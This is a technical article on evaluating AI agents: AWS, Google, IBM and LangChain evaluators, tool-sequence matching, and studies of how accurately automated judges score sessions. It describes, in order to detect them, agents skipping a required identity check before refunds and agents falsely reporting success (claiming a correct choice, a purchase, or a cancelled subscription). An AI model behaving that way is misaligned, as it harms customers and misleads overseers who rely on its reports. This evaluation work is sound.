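AWS later added two evaluators for agents that use skills. A skill is a reusable instruction file, named `SKILL.md`, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The refund agent might have one for damaged goods, with four steps: look up the order, verify the customer's identity, offer a refund or a replacement, and carry out the customer's choice.

According to AWS's *Skill evaluators*, both evaluators return one result each time the agent loads a skill and attach that result to the tool call that loaded the file.

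Skill Selection Accuracy measures whether the agent chose a suitable skill. The judge receives the skill's name, the user's request, the conversation up to the point where the agent loaded the skill and, if the framework records it, the list of available skills. It answers yes (1) or no (0), and how well the agent then used the skill doesn't affect the score. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, don't record the list. Without it, the judge can still recognise that a skill for lost parcels doesn't suit a request about a broken kettle, but it can't tell whether the agent passed over a better skill.

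Skill Instruction Following tests whether the agent followed the instructions in the skill file. The judge receives the file's full text, identifies the prescribed steps, and decides whether the agent carried out each one fully, partly or not at all. It then gives one of five evenly spaced overall grades, from "Not Followed" (0) to "Fully Followed" (1).

AWS classes both as tool-level evaluators, but this one needs the whole session. The agent has to load a skill before it can follow it, so a record that ended when the skill was loaded would contain few or none of the skill's steps. In the kettle case, the agent might load the skill on the first request, look up the order and verify the customer. It would issue the refund in a later trace, only after she had replied that she preferred a refund to a replacement.

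The overall grade can hide a serious omission. An agent that skipped the identity check but completed the other three steps could get the second-highest grade, "Mostly Followed", and so could an agent that verified the customer but forgot to offer a replacement. Both would score 0.75, even though only the first would have paid an impostor. The judge's explanation should include the skipped step, but a chart of average scores won't show it.

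Both evaluators also work only if the agent loads a skill. If the agent handles the whole refund without opening the skill file, the service produces no result, which AWS describes as expected behaviour. A shop that requires the skill for every damaged item would have to check separately that the agent loaded it.

### Scoring the refund without an identity check

In the earlier session, the agent looked up order 4417, sent a $38 refund without calling `verify_identity` and politely told the customer when to expect it. For comparison, in a second session a stranger asked for the same refund. The agent looked up the order and ran the identity check, which failed, so it declined the refund and explained how the buyer could claim it.

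The scores below are invented, but they are what careful judges might give:

| Evaluator | Level | Refund without the check | Correct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Success Rate | Session | 1 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | Trace | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Faithfulness | Trace | 1 | 1 |
| Tool Selection Accuracy (average of two calls) | Tool call | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tool Parameter Accuracy (average of two calls) | Tool call | 1 | 1 |
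| Average | | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The agent that broke the rule has a much higher average score than the one that kept it, even though no judge made a mistake. The customer got her money, the message was clear and true, and the inputs were right. The only sign of trouble is the 0 for `issue_refund`, which lowers Tool Selection Accuracy to 0.5.

Even that 0 requires the rule to be in the judge's input. AWS says its judges examine the agent's system instructions, so a policy written there might be enough. The list of available tools includes their descriptions, so the shop could also say in the `issue_refund` description that the tool requires a successful identity check. If the rule were only in a staff handbook, the judge would have no basis for marking the refund as wrong, and the session's average would rise to 0.97.

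Instruction Following is the built-in evaluator that best fits this fault. If it scores the improper refund 0 and the refusal 1, adding its scores to the table brings both averages to 0.72, so the two sessions look equally good.

Averaging over many sessions hides the fault further. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and skips the check in 20 of them. If a normal session has three tool calls and a faulty one has two, the agent makes 2,980 calls, of which 20 are unjustified. Its average Tool Selection Accuracy is 99.3%, even though it sent one refund in 50 to someone it had not verified.

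AWS advises developers to assess each aspect of an agent's behaviour separately, because the pattern of scores helps them find the cause of a problem. For instance, high tool selection scores with a low goal success rate suggest that the agent lacks a tool it needs or struggles with tasks that take several calls in a row. The improper refund shows the opposite pattern, since the agent met the goal but made an unjustified call. Developers can look for this pattern to find sessions in which the agent pleased customers by breaking rules.

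### Writing a judge for one business

Customers can't change the prompts or models of the built-in evaluators, but they can write their own. They choose the level (session, response or tool call), the model, the instructions and a scale of up to 20 grades, each with a definition. AWS automatically adds a request for a reason and a score. It recommends starting with a yes-or-no scale when in doubt, including one to three scored examples, and avoiding overlap between evaluators.

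A custom judge can give one rule priority over all other criteria. In an example from AWS, an agent is allowed to answer only questions about weather and mathematics. The judge grades accuracy on a five-point scale, but it must give "Very Poor" to any answer outside those two subjects, however accurate.

The shop could write a session-level judge along the same lines. It could tell the judge to find every refund, determine whether a successful identity check for the same customer came first, and fail the session if any refund lacks one. A third label could cover records that are too incomplete to decide. This judge would be far more likely to catch the fault than Helpfulness or Goal Success Rate, but the shop doesn't need a language model here because the question has an exact answer.

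### When code is the better choice

A code-based evaluator is a small program that the customer writes and AWS runs. According to AWS's *Custom code-based evaluator*, the program receives the session's spans, along with the identifier of the trace or tool call to score, if there is one. It must return a label such as "PASS", and may add a number and an explanation. If it can't reach a verdict, it can return an error instead.

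For the identity rule, the program could work as follows:

1. Put the session's tool calls in order of time.
2. For each refund, look for an earlier call to `verify_identity` that succeeded for the same customer.
3. Return "FAIL" and name the refund if there is no such call.
4. Return "PASS" if every refund has one, and "NO REFUND" if the agent issued none.

The program has to read the identity check's result, because a test that looked only for the tool's name would pass an agent that ran the check, saw it fail and paid anyway. The separate label for sessions without refunds keeps hundreds of delivery questions from inflating the pass rate.

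AWS's *Build custom code-based evaluators in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* demonstrates similar checks on an agent that gives stockbrokers market information. One program checks that the agent first identified the broker, then used that broker's stored profile, and only then fetched market data and news. Another checks that tool results have the expected format. A third compares the share prices in the agent's answers with a market data source, allowing a difference of 2% by default. That tolerance looks generous, since the article warns that a 0.1% error can change a trading decision.

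The article's fourth program looks for personal data in the agent's messages. A social security number or card number fails the session, while too many names or email addresses only lower the score. The program finds this data with Amazon Comprehend, a machine learning service that can miss things, so a check written in code is not always exact.

Code is a better choice than a judge when the criterion is exact and the record contains everything needed to apply it. In AWS's examples, code checks that a response contains the pay figure $8,333.33 and that a request number follows a fixed pattern. Code can just as easily check that a refund does not exceed what the customer paid. Because these checks cost a fraction as much as a judge, a company can afford to run them on every session.

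Some limits are better enforced by a rule than checked by an evaluator afterwards. In an example from AWS, a written rule lets the agent use the refund tool only for amounts under $200. The rule blocks a larger refund before any money moves, while an evaluator would find it only after the fact. The evaluator is still useful for confirming that the rule works.

Even an exact check can give the wrong result if the record is incomplete. AWS may truncate a record larger than 6 megabytes, so in a very long session the program might miss an identity check that took place.

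### How other evaluator sets divide the work

Microsoft offers agent evaluators in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. One gives a single rating from 1 to 5 for whether the agent made the right calls with the right inputs, then converts it to a pass or fail. Others judge tool selection and tool inputs separately, as AWS does. Microsoft's input evaluator is stricter than the Strands one because its six criteria include each value's type and format as well as its source in the conversation. If an agent entered "thirty-eight dollars" where the refund tool expected the number 38, the value could pass the Strands evaluator because it is traceable to the conversation, but it would fail Microsoft's.

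AWS now also runs evaluators from two open-source libraries, DeepEval and AutoEval, described in its *Third-party evaluators*. They check several things that Amazon's original 13 do not, such as whether the agent remembered what the user told it earlier and whether it exposed personal information. DeepEval's ToolUse gives one score for both the choice of tool and its inputs. AWS says it has tested and benchmarked its own evaluators but makes no claims about the quality of the third-party ones.

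Evaluators with similar names can score different things. Like Goal Success Rate, DeepEval's TaskCompletion tests whether the agent accomplished the user's goal, but it scores a single trace instead of a whole session. In the two-trace kettle session, the agent's first response asks whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. TaskCompletion could mark that trace as incomplete, while Goal Success Rate would pass the session. A company that switched from TaskCompletion to Goal Success Rate might see its completion rate jump without any change in the agent.

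### Convenience and fit

With built-in evaluators, developers don't have to choose a model, write and test a prompt, or arrange computing capacity. They can also compare several agents on the same questions. There is little reason for every company to write its own judge for general faults, such as invented facts or harmful content.

The built-in evaluators are less suited to checking a company's own rules. AWS recommends that customer service agents start with Helpfulness, Goal Success Rate and Instruction Following. Only Instruction Following is likely to give a low score to a refund made without an identity check, and the other two may give it a high score. The shop could sensibly use the built-in Faithfulness and Goal Success Rate evaluators, code to verify the identity check and the refund limit, and a custom judge to assess whether a refusal was justified.

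In *Evaluators*, AWS promises to keep improving its built-in evaluators, so a score could change because AWS has updated the judge, including its fixed prompt. By contrast, AWS locks custom evaluators while they are scoring live sessions. Developers can also run a built-in evaluator's prompt on a model of their choice, although AWS doesn't check that the model judges well. They can watch for changes by keeping a few dozen old sessions and rescoring them occasionally. Since the sessions are the same, a different score means that the evaluator has changed or that its verdicts vary from run to run.

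## Expected answers, assertions and tool sequences

A judge that scores a session without a reference has to infer what the customer wanted, but a developer who writes a test before release already knows this and can include it in the test. Amazon, Google, IBM and LangChain (which makes open-source software for building agents) all let developers write such tests. They differ mainly in how much of the session the developer has to specify in advance.

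### Amazon's three kinds of reference

AWS's *Dataset schema* defines a test dataset as a list of scenarios, each of which is one conversation with the agent. In a predefined scenario, the developer writes the customer's messages beforehand, and the service sends them one after another without changing them. She can add up to three kinds of reference. For the kettle refund, they might be:

| Reference | Applies to | Example | Evaluator that uses it |
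|---|---|---|---|
| Expected response | One turn | "We have refunded $38 for your kettle." | Correctness |
| Assertions | Whole session | "The agent verified the customer's identity before issuing the refund." | Goal Success Rate |
| Expected tool names | Whole session | `lookup_order`, `verify_identity`, `issue_refund` | Three sequence matchers |

The service pairs expected responses with traces by position, so it compares the agent's second response with the second expected one. This works only if the conversation follows the script. If the agent asks for a postcode before offering a refund or a replacement, the script still sends "A refund, please" as the second message, and the judge compares the agent's reply with a confirmation that belongs later.

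An expected response gives the Correctness judge facts it otherwise lacks, so the judge can detect when an agent repeats the database's incorrect price of $83 for the kettle.

The score also depends on how the answers are compared. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, includes a score called ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share. If the expected answer is "Your $38 refund will arrive in three to five days", an answer that wrongly says $83 but is otherwise identical shares nine words out of ten and scores 0.9. "We've sent $38 back to your card" is correct but scores only about a third. ADK therefore also offers a judge that compares meaning. AWS gives a similar example of a custom judge, with instructions to accept different wording but penalise contradictions and missing facts.

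Assertions replace the goals that the Goal Success Rate judge would otherwise infer. For example, if the developer asserts that the agent declines a stranger's refund request after the identity check fails, a session in which the agent correctly refuses will pass.

In the version from Strands Agents, a session succeeds only if it satisfies every assertion, so a longer list gives the judge more chances to fail a good session by mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true assertions and its errors are independent, a good session with ten assertions fails about 18% of the time. AWS's *evaluate*, the reference page for its scoring command, allows up to 100 assertions, and a good session with that many would fail about 87% of the time.

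### Five ways to compare tool calls

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines five measures that compare an agent's tool calls with a reference:

- **Exact match:** the run has the same calls as the reference, in the same order, and no others.
- **In-order match:** the run has all the reference calls in the right order, possibly with extra calls.
- **Any-order match:** the run has all the reference calls in any order, possibly with extra calls.
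- **Precision:** the share of the run's calls that also appear in the reference.
- **Recall:** the share of the reference's calls that also appear in the run.

The first three give 0 or 1, and the other two can give any value from 0 to 1. Amazon's three matchers correspond to the first three. ADK offers the same three and uses exact matching by default.

Suppose the reference is `lookup_order`, `verify_identity`, `issue_refund`. In one run, the agent also searches the refund policy after looking up the order. In another, it skips the identity check. In a third, it verifies the customer before looking up the order. A comparison of tool names gives these results:

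| Measure | Extra policy search | No identity check | First two calls swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Exact matching fails all three runs, although only the one without the identity check breaks shop policy. In-order matching accepts the run with the extra search but rejects the one that swaps the order lookup and the identity check. The swap is harmless if the identity check doesn't need the lookup's result, and it may be safer, because the agent then verifies the customer before opening an order.

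Any-order matching gives the right verdict on all three runs, but it would also pass an agent that sent the money before checking the customer's identity. Only exact matching would fail an agent that refunded the kettle twice. That agent would pass both in-order and any-order matching, and it would have perfect precision and recall by Google's definitions.

Combining precision and recall into one number can rank the runs badly. An evaluator from Pydantic, a Python software company, finds the longest series of reference calls that the run contains in the right order. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of calls in the run, and recall is the same length divided by the number of calls in the reference. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. The run with the extra search scores 0.86, the one missing the identity check 0.80 and the one with the harmless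 swap 0.67, so a run that breaks the policy scores higher than one that follows it.

Matchers with similar names can also apply different rules. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes an "unordered" mode that requires the same calls in any order. This mode would fail the run with the extra policy search, while Amazon's any-order matcher passes it. LangChain's equivalent of Amazon's matcher is "superset", which allows extra calls. Its "subset" mode allows missing calls and fails a run only for calls outside the reference. A developer might use it to check that an agent stays within its task, but it would pass the run that issues a refund without an identity check.

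Amazon compares one list of expected tool calls with the whole session, while ADK scores each turn separately and averages the results. Suppose the reference puts the lookup and the identity check in the first turn and the refund in the second, but the agent delays the identity check until the second turn, just before the refund. Amazon's exact matcher passes the session because the overall order is the same. ADK's exact matching gives it 0 because neither turn has exactly the expected calls.

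### Checking the inputs to each call

Amazon's expected sequence contains only tool names. If the agent refunds $380 instead of $38, all three of its matchers still pass the session.

Google Cloud's references also include the inputs to each tool call. In one of its examples, the agent should turn off device 2 but turns off device 3. This run would pass if only the tool names were compared, but it fails Google's exact match, which requires identical calls. LangChain also compares inputs by default, though developers can relax the comparison.

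IBM makes correct inputs a condition of success. According to IBM's documentation for watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for business agents, the agent must make all the required calls in the correct order with the expected inputs, and must also give a good final answer. Developers can choose how strictly to compare each input:

| Setting | Rule | Possible use in a refund call |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (default) | The value must match exactly | Order number and amount |
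| Fuzzy | The value must have a similar meaning | Reason for the refund, written in free text |
| Optional | The agent may leave it out, but any value must match | Currency, if the shop has a default |
| Ignore | Any value passes | An internal note |

Fuzzy matching uses a language model to decide whether the two texts mean the same thing, with numerical measures of text similarity as a fallback. The comparison is less likely to fail over differences in wording, but its result depends partly on the model's judgment.

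For some inputs, a limit works better than an exact value. Anthropic's sample refund test accepts any amount up to 100, which would catch a $380 refund for the kettle but not an $83 one.

Even correct inputs don't show that a call worked, so an evaluator still has to read the result of the identity check.

### Simulated customers and missing references

Scripted messages stay the same whatever the agent says, so Amazon also lets a language model play the customer, as in τ-bench. In AWS's *User simulation*, the developer writes the customer's background and goal, and can add traits such as impatience. After each response from the agent, the model produces its reasoning, its next message and a signal for whether the goal has been reached. The conversation ends when the model signals success or the conversation reaches a turn limit, ten by default.

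That signal is weak evidence of success. The simulated customer decides from the agent's responses, so it might well end the conversation satisfied after the agent falsely reported a refund. If the agent keeps correctly refusing a simulated stranger, the stranger never reaches its goal and may go on asking until the limit. This is a useful test, as long as the developer doesn't count reaching the limit as a failure.

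Simulated scenarios can include assertions, but not expected responses or an expected tool sequence, because the developer doesn't know in advance what the customer will say or which tools the agent will need. If the customer chooses a replacement, for example, the agent has no reason to call `issue_refund`. AWS advises developers to write assertions about the outcome that hold whatever path the conversation takes, such as "Agent offers a replacement or refund". ADK likewise supports simulated users in its tests of response quality against written criteria, but not in its tests of tool sequences or reference responses.

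IBM also uses a language model as the customer, but checks the agent against a fixed set of tool calls with fixed inputs. This works because the developer puts every necessary detail into the customer's "user story". In IBM's example, an employee wants to see a time-off schedule, and the story supplies the username and both dates. However the employee phrases the request, the agent needs to find the same assignment number and fetch the same schedule. A story that let the customer choose between a refund and a replacement would not work with this test, because the correct calls would depend on the choice. IBM's approach therefore allows more exact checking, but only of conversations whose result the developer has fixed.

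AWS's *Dataset evaluations* explains that if a scenario has no references, the service sends its scoring request without them. Goal Success Rate then infers the customer's goals, and Correctness judges without an expected answer. The evaluators keep the same names, so a developer who writes assertions for only half of her scenarios could easily average two different measures. AWS does report any reference that an evaluator received but didn't use, such as an expected response sent to Helpfulness.

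A sequence matcher can't infer its reference in this way, so it needs a list of expected tool calls. The list can be empty, which means that the agent should call no tools. By the definitions above, only exact matching can enforce an empty list, because the other kinds of matching accept extra calls and would pass every run.

Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes another option for tests without a reference, called "adaptive rubrics". The service creates pass-or-fail criteria for each case, and a language model applies them. This saves the developer work, but the generated criteria are unlikely to include the shop's identity rule unless the service has the shop's policy.

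### Arguments over fixed sequences

LangChain recommends matching an agent's tool calls against a fixed sequence when the procedure is well defined, such as when the agent must look up a policy before authorising an action. Like other checks written in code, the comparison takes little compute and gives the same result each time.

Checking an agent's tool calls can also detect problems that don't affect the outcome. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a test of whether an agent uses web search when someone asks about the weather. An agent that answers from memory might be right by chance, but it would be wrong on another day. Mullen and Gunderman, engineers at Google, argue that small checks like this show developers which behaviour has changed, while a drop in an overall benchmark score does not.

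Anthropic considers tests that require a fixed sequence of steps too rigid and prefers to grade results. Mullen and Gunderman agree for complex tasks. They would use strict checks only for simple tasks with one best solution, and otherwise have a judge decide whether the agent solved the problem safely.

Rigid tests can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose an agent makes a harmless extra policy search in 10% of sessions and, more seriously, skips the identity check in another 2%. Exact matching passes 88% of its sessions. A new version never skips the check but makes the extra search in 30% of sessions, so its score falls to 70%.

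Developers may then be tempted to change the agent to suit the test. BrowserAct's *google adk docs adk eval guide*, a copy of guidance for ADK users, warns that models often take extra actions, such as searching the web after saving a user's preferences. One of its suggested fixes is to tell the agent not to search. This makes sense if the search is wasteful or risky, but not if it helps the user. Another is to add every tool the agent might call to the expected list, but with exact matching, a run would then fail whenever the agent didn't need one of those tools. The guide's other suggestions, looser matching or a judge with written criteria, are better when the extra step does no harm.

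The disagreement is mostly about steps that the shop's policy doesn't require. A fixed sequence gives these steps as much weight as the identity check.

### Several references, partial order and rules

The developer could loosen the test by listing both acceptable orders of the first two calls and passing a run that exactly matches either. Amazon's format allows only one sequence per scenario, so she would need her own code to do this.

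Another is a partial order, which specifies only the order that matters. IBM's datasets record which steps depend on which others. IBM's example is a simple chain, but a developer could make `issue_refund` depend on both `lookup_order` and `verify_identity` without specifying which of those two comes first. Listing dependencies can be much shorter than listing every acceptable sequence. If an agent has to make five independent lookups before a refund, the developer lists five dependencies instead of 120 sequences.

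A third option is a rule that applies to any session, such as "a successful identity check must come before every refund". The table shows how each option handles six runs, assuming that the partial order allows extra calls.

| Run | Should it pass? | Exact match with either of two references | Partial order | Identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra policy search | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
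| First two calls swapped | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No identity check | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refund before identity check | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Second refund for the same kettle | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Agent stops after the lookup | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Accepting two references handles the swap but not the extra search. The partial order handles both but misses the second refund. Adding a limit of one refund per order would give the right verdict on all six runs.

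A session without a refund can't break the identity rule, so the rule passes the agent that stops after the lookup and would always pass an agent that did nothing. The rule needs to be paired with a check that the database contains exactly one refund of $38. Together, the two checks classify all six runs correctly.

For the refund agent, the rule and the database check are probably better. A partial order has to be rewritten for each kind of task, and one that requires a refund would fail a session in which the customer chose a replacement. The identity rule needs no such changes, and it also works on live sessions, where AWS doesn't allow custom judges that depend on references. A fixed sequence or a partial order still suits a procedure in which every step is required, such as a bank's process for freezing a stolen card.

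AWS also gives an example of a custom judge that compares the expected and actual sequences but allows small deviations, such as an extra logging call, and scores each run 0, 0.5 or 1. This judge would probably accept the policy search, but it might give the run without an identity check 0.5 for a partial match. To prevent that, the developer would still have to write a rule specifying which steps the agent must never skip.

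She could also write the rule as an assertion. This takes no programming and works with simulated customers, but a judge then has to notice the order of two calls in a record that may be very long.

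## How accurately automatic judges score whole sessions

An automatic judge can misjudge whether, for example, an agent verified a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Researchers measure how often judges are right by comparing their verdicts with human scores or with faults planted in the sessions. Some judges do no better than chance, while others agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Accuracy depends heavily on what information the judge is given and how concrete the question is.

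### Precision, recall and agreement beyond chance

Suppose people score 100 sessions of the refund agent, and a judge scores the same sessions:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Precision is the share of passed sessions that are actually good, here 63 of 69, or 91%. Recall is the share of good sessions that the judge passes, here 63 of 70, or 90%. A judge that passes a session only when it is nearly certain will have high precision but low recall.

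The judge agrees with people on 87% of sessions, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If people pass 70% of sessions and the judge passed 69% at random, they would agree on 57.6% of sessions (0.70 × 0.69 where both pass, plus 0.30 × 0.31 where both fail). Cohen's kappa divides the judge's agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.69. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

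Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the same judge scores an agent that succeeds in only 30% of sessions. The judge still passes 90% of the good sessions and 20% of the bad ones, but its precision falls to 66% because there are more bad sessions to pass by mistake.

### AgentRewardBench and the judges of 2025

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic judges on 1,302 sessions of web agents. The agents used four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and working with office systems. Six experts labelled the sessions for success, side effects and repetition. Two experts who labelled the same session agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

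The 12 judges used different models and inputs. Some received the agent's actions and reasoning with a screenshot of the final page, others received a text version of that page, and one received a summary of how the pages had changed. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with the text version, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, so about three in ten of the sessions it passed were failures. Precision was low partly because the agents often failed. On WebArena, one of the study's five benchmarks, the best agent succeeded in only 55% of tasks.

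The judges also accepted the agent's account too readily. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen correctly, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge reported a purchase.

Lù and colleagues also checked the benchmarks' own rule-based scoring against the experts. It had higher precision than any judge, 83.8%, but its recall was only 55.9%. One rule expected the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer. The success rates on WebArena show both kinds of error:

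| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge scored every agent higher than the experts did, and the rules scored every agent lower. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL nine points lower. The judge reversed the order because it overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and GPT-4o by only 8.

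Rule-based checks still make mistakes on newer tasks. In *SCALECUA* (2026), programs that checked the work of desktop agents agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 sessions.

### More accurate judges in 2026

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the best judge reached 90.9% accuracy on 931 sessions of phone agents, about half of them successful. Pairs of human labellers agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The best judge was simply Gemini 3 Flash, given the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. With only the last screenshot, its accuracy fell to 85.5%. Models also erred in different directions on the hardest sessions, where one mostly failed good work and another mostly passed bad work.

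*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate judge from Microsoft, the Universal Verifier. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the session, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores process and outcome separately, so an agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page gets a good process score and a failed outcome.

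The Universal Verifier marked 1% to 8% of failed sessions as successful. Among earlier judges, WebVoyager's did so for at least 45% and WebJudge for at least 22%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better design from that of a better model, since the Universal Verifier used GPT-5.2 and the older judges used GPT-4o and o4-mini.

Automatic judges do especially well on concrete questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on tasks with personal preferences, a judge and human labellers agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models with people on 200 programming-agent sessions. The judges agreed closely with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every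 action through a long log.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) contains 3,808 tool-calling tasks at three levels of difficulty, each with a correct sequence that a program can check. Judges of all sizes reached a ceiling of 77% to 82% accuracy on the hard tasks when they weren't given the correct sequence. Structured criteria improved agreement by up to 6.5 points, but giving a judge the correct sequence sometimes made its judgments worse. A developer who adds a reference to a judge's prompt should therefore check that it helps.

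### Faults that never reach the judge

Human labels are slow to collect and sometimes wrong. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids the need for such labels by planting faults in correct sessions. The sessions take place at a simulated support desk, which is much like the shop with the refund agent and has seven tools. The desk's written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund, but the refund tool works without one, so an agent can skip the check.

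A fixed script handles each case correctly, as automatic tests confirm. Another program then changes one step, for example by removing the eligibility check, and replays the session so that the tool results match the changed calls. Every faulty session therefore has a matching correct session, and the location and type of the fault are known exactly.

Mohammadi tested several judges on 300 faulty sessions, 50 for each of six fault types, and 100 clean ones. Two of the judges used the same small open model, Qwen2.5 14B. One read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other read every step and had instructions to check each one. The table gives the share of sessions in which each judge reported a fault:

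| Planted fault | Does the final reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool, invented input, missing eligibility check or wrong refund amount (200 sessions) | No | 34% to 76%, depending on the type | 100% |
| Agent stops too early (50) | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise in the reply (50) | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| No fault (100) | – | 33% | 0% |

Mohammadi uses "recall" for the share of faulty sessions that a judge flags, whereas Lù and colleagues use it for the share of good sessions that a judge passes. By Mohammadi's definition, the reply-only judge has a recall of up to 76% on faults it could not see. If the planted fault leaves the reply unchanged, this judge receives the same text for the session with the fault and the session without it, so even a very capable model has no basis for giving them different verdicts.

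The apparent detections of missing eligibility checks were false alarms that happened to fall on faulty sessions. The judge tended to flag sessions in which a reply announced a refund, including 13 of 17 clean sessions with a full-price refund. A missing eligibility check only occurs in sessions with a refund, so the judge flagged many of the faulty sessions too.

Mohammadi subtracts the share of matching clean sessions that a judge flags from the share of faulty sessions it flags. For the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the difference is zero for the reply-only judge and 100 percentage points for the step-checking judge. Another judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty sessions but also every clean one.

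The judge's instructions also affect its scores. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, the difference on hidden faults fell from 100 to 69 points.

The step-checking judge rarely checked the reply against the record. In one session the agent falsely told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the session with a stated confidence of 92%. It caught only nine of the 50 invented promises, and eight of those nine used the same sentence about a voucher. Taking a majority vote of three runs tripled the cost without a measurable benefit, because the runs mostly missed the same faults. A separate judge for the reply's claims might do better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

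The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean sessions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live sessions were faulty, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi used the 14B model as the agent in 60 sessions, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all cases of the agent stopping too early. The step-checking judge caught only six of the 13 and flagged four of the other 47 sessions. The reply-only judge caught 11 but flagged 18 of the 47. Larger models would probably do better on natural faults, but no model can detect a fault if its input contains no sign of it.

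### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge could look for the missing evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent-as-a-judge" for evaluators that run their own checks, such as reading a file or querying a database, before reaching a verdict.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such access helps. It has 155 tasks and 516 sessions involving web search, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office software tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions to restore the environment to its final state, so the judge can open the files, query the tables or look at the screen. For search tasks, the judge can look up sources on the web.

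Two models judged the sessions with and without tools. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Judge model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |

The benefit of tools varied widely. With them, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 45% to 76% on PowerPoint tasks, but only from 65.5% to 67.3% on tasks with a Postgres database. More turns for inspecting the environment improved the scores, but more reasoning did not always help. A stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without any, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

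Even the best-scoring judge makes many errors. If half of the sessions are good, a judge that passes every session has an F1 of 67%. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared judges of this kind on human-preference benchmarks.

For the kettle refund, a judge with access to the payment system could find out whether the refund was rejected after the session ended. It would need the payment history and not just the current balance, because an employee might have since sent the money by hand. Its access should also be read-only, so it can't issue a refund during the check.

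### Judging steps and subgoals

A single verdict on a long session doesn't show how far the agent got. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. People then labelled every step of the recorded sessions, spending 5 to 20 hours on each task and producing 67,264 labels. For each step, they noted which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it.

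The Nvidia researchers gave each whole session to a judge in one request and compared its labels with the human ones. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and "no" so that the more common answer doesn't dominate. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and the human scores come from a second person who labelled the same steps independently.

| Question about each step | Judge | Second person |
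|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the step aimed at? | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9% | 91.6% |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7% | 94.1% |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3% | 97.6% |

The judge is nearly as reliable as a person at recognising completed work, but much worse at recognising that something can't be done. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, since a missing menu option may turn up later in a submenu. That explains only part of the gap at most, because the two people agreed on feasibility with a kappa of 0.85. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in only 5.1%. The judge's figure was 9.7% with reasoning switched off, so reasoning seems to have made it more likely to overestimate feasibility.

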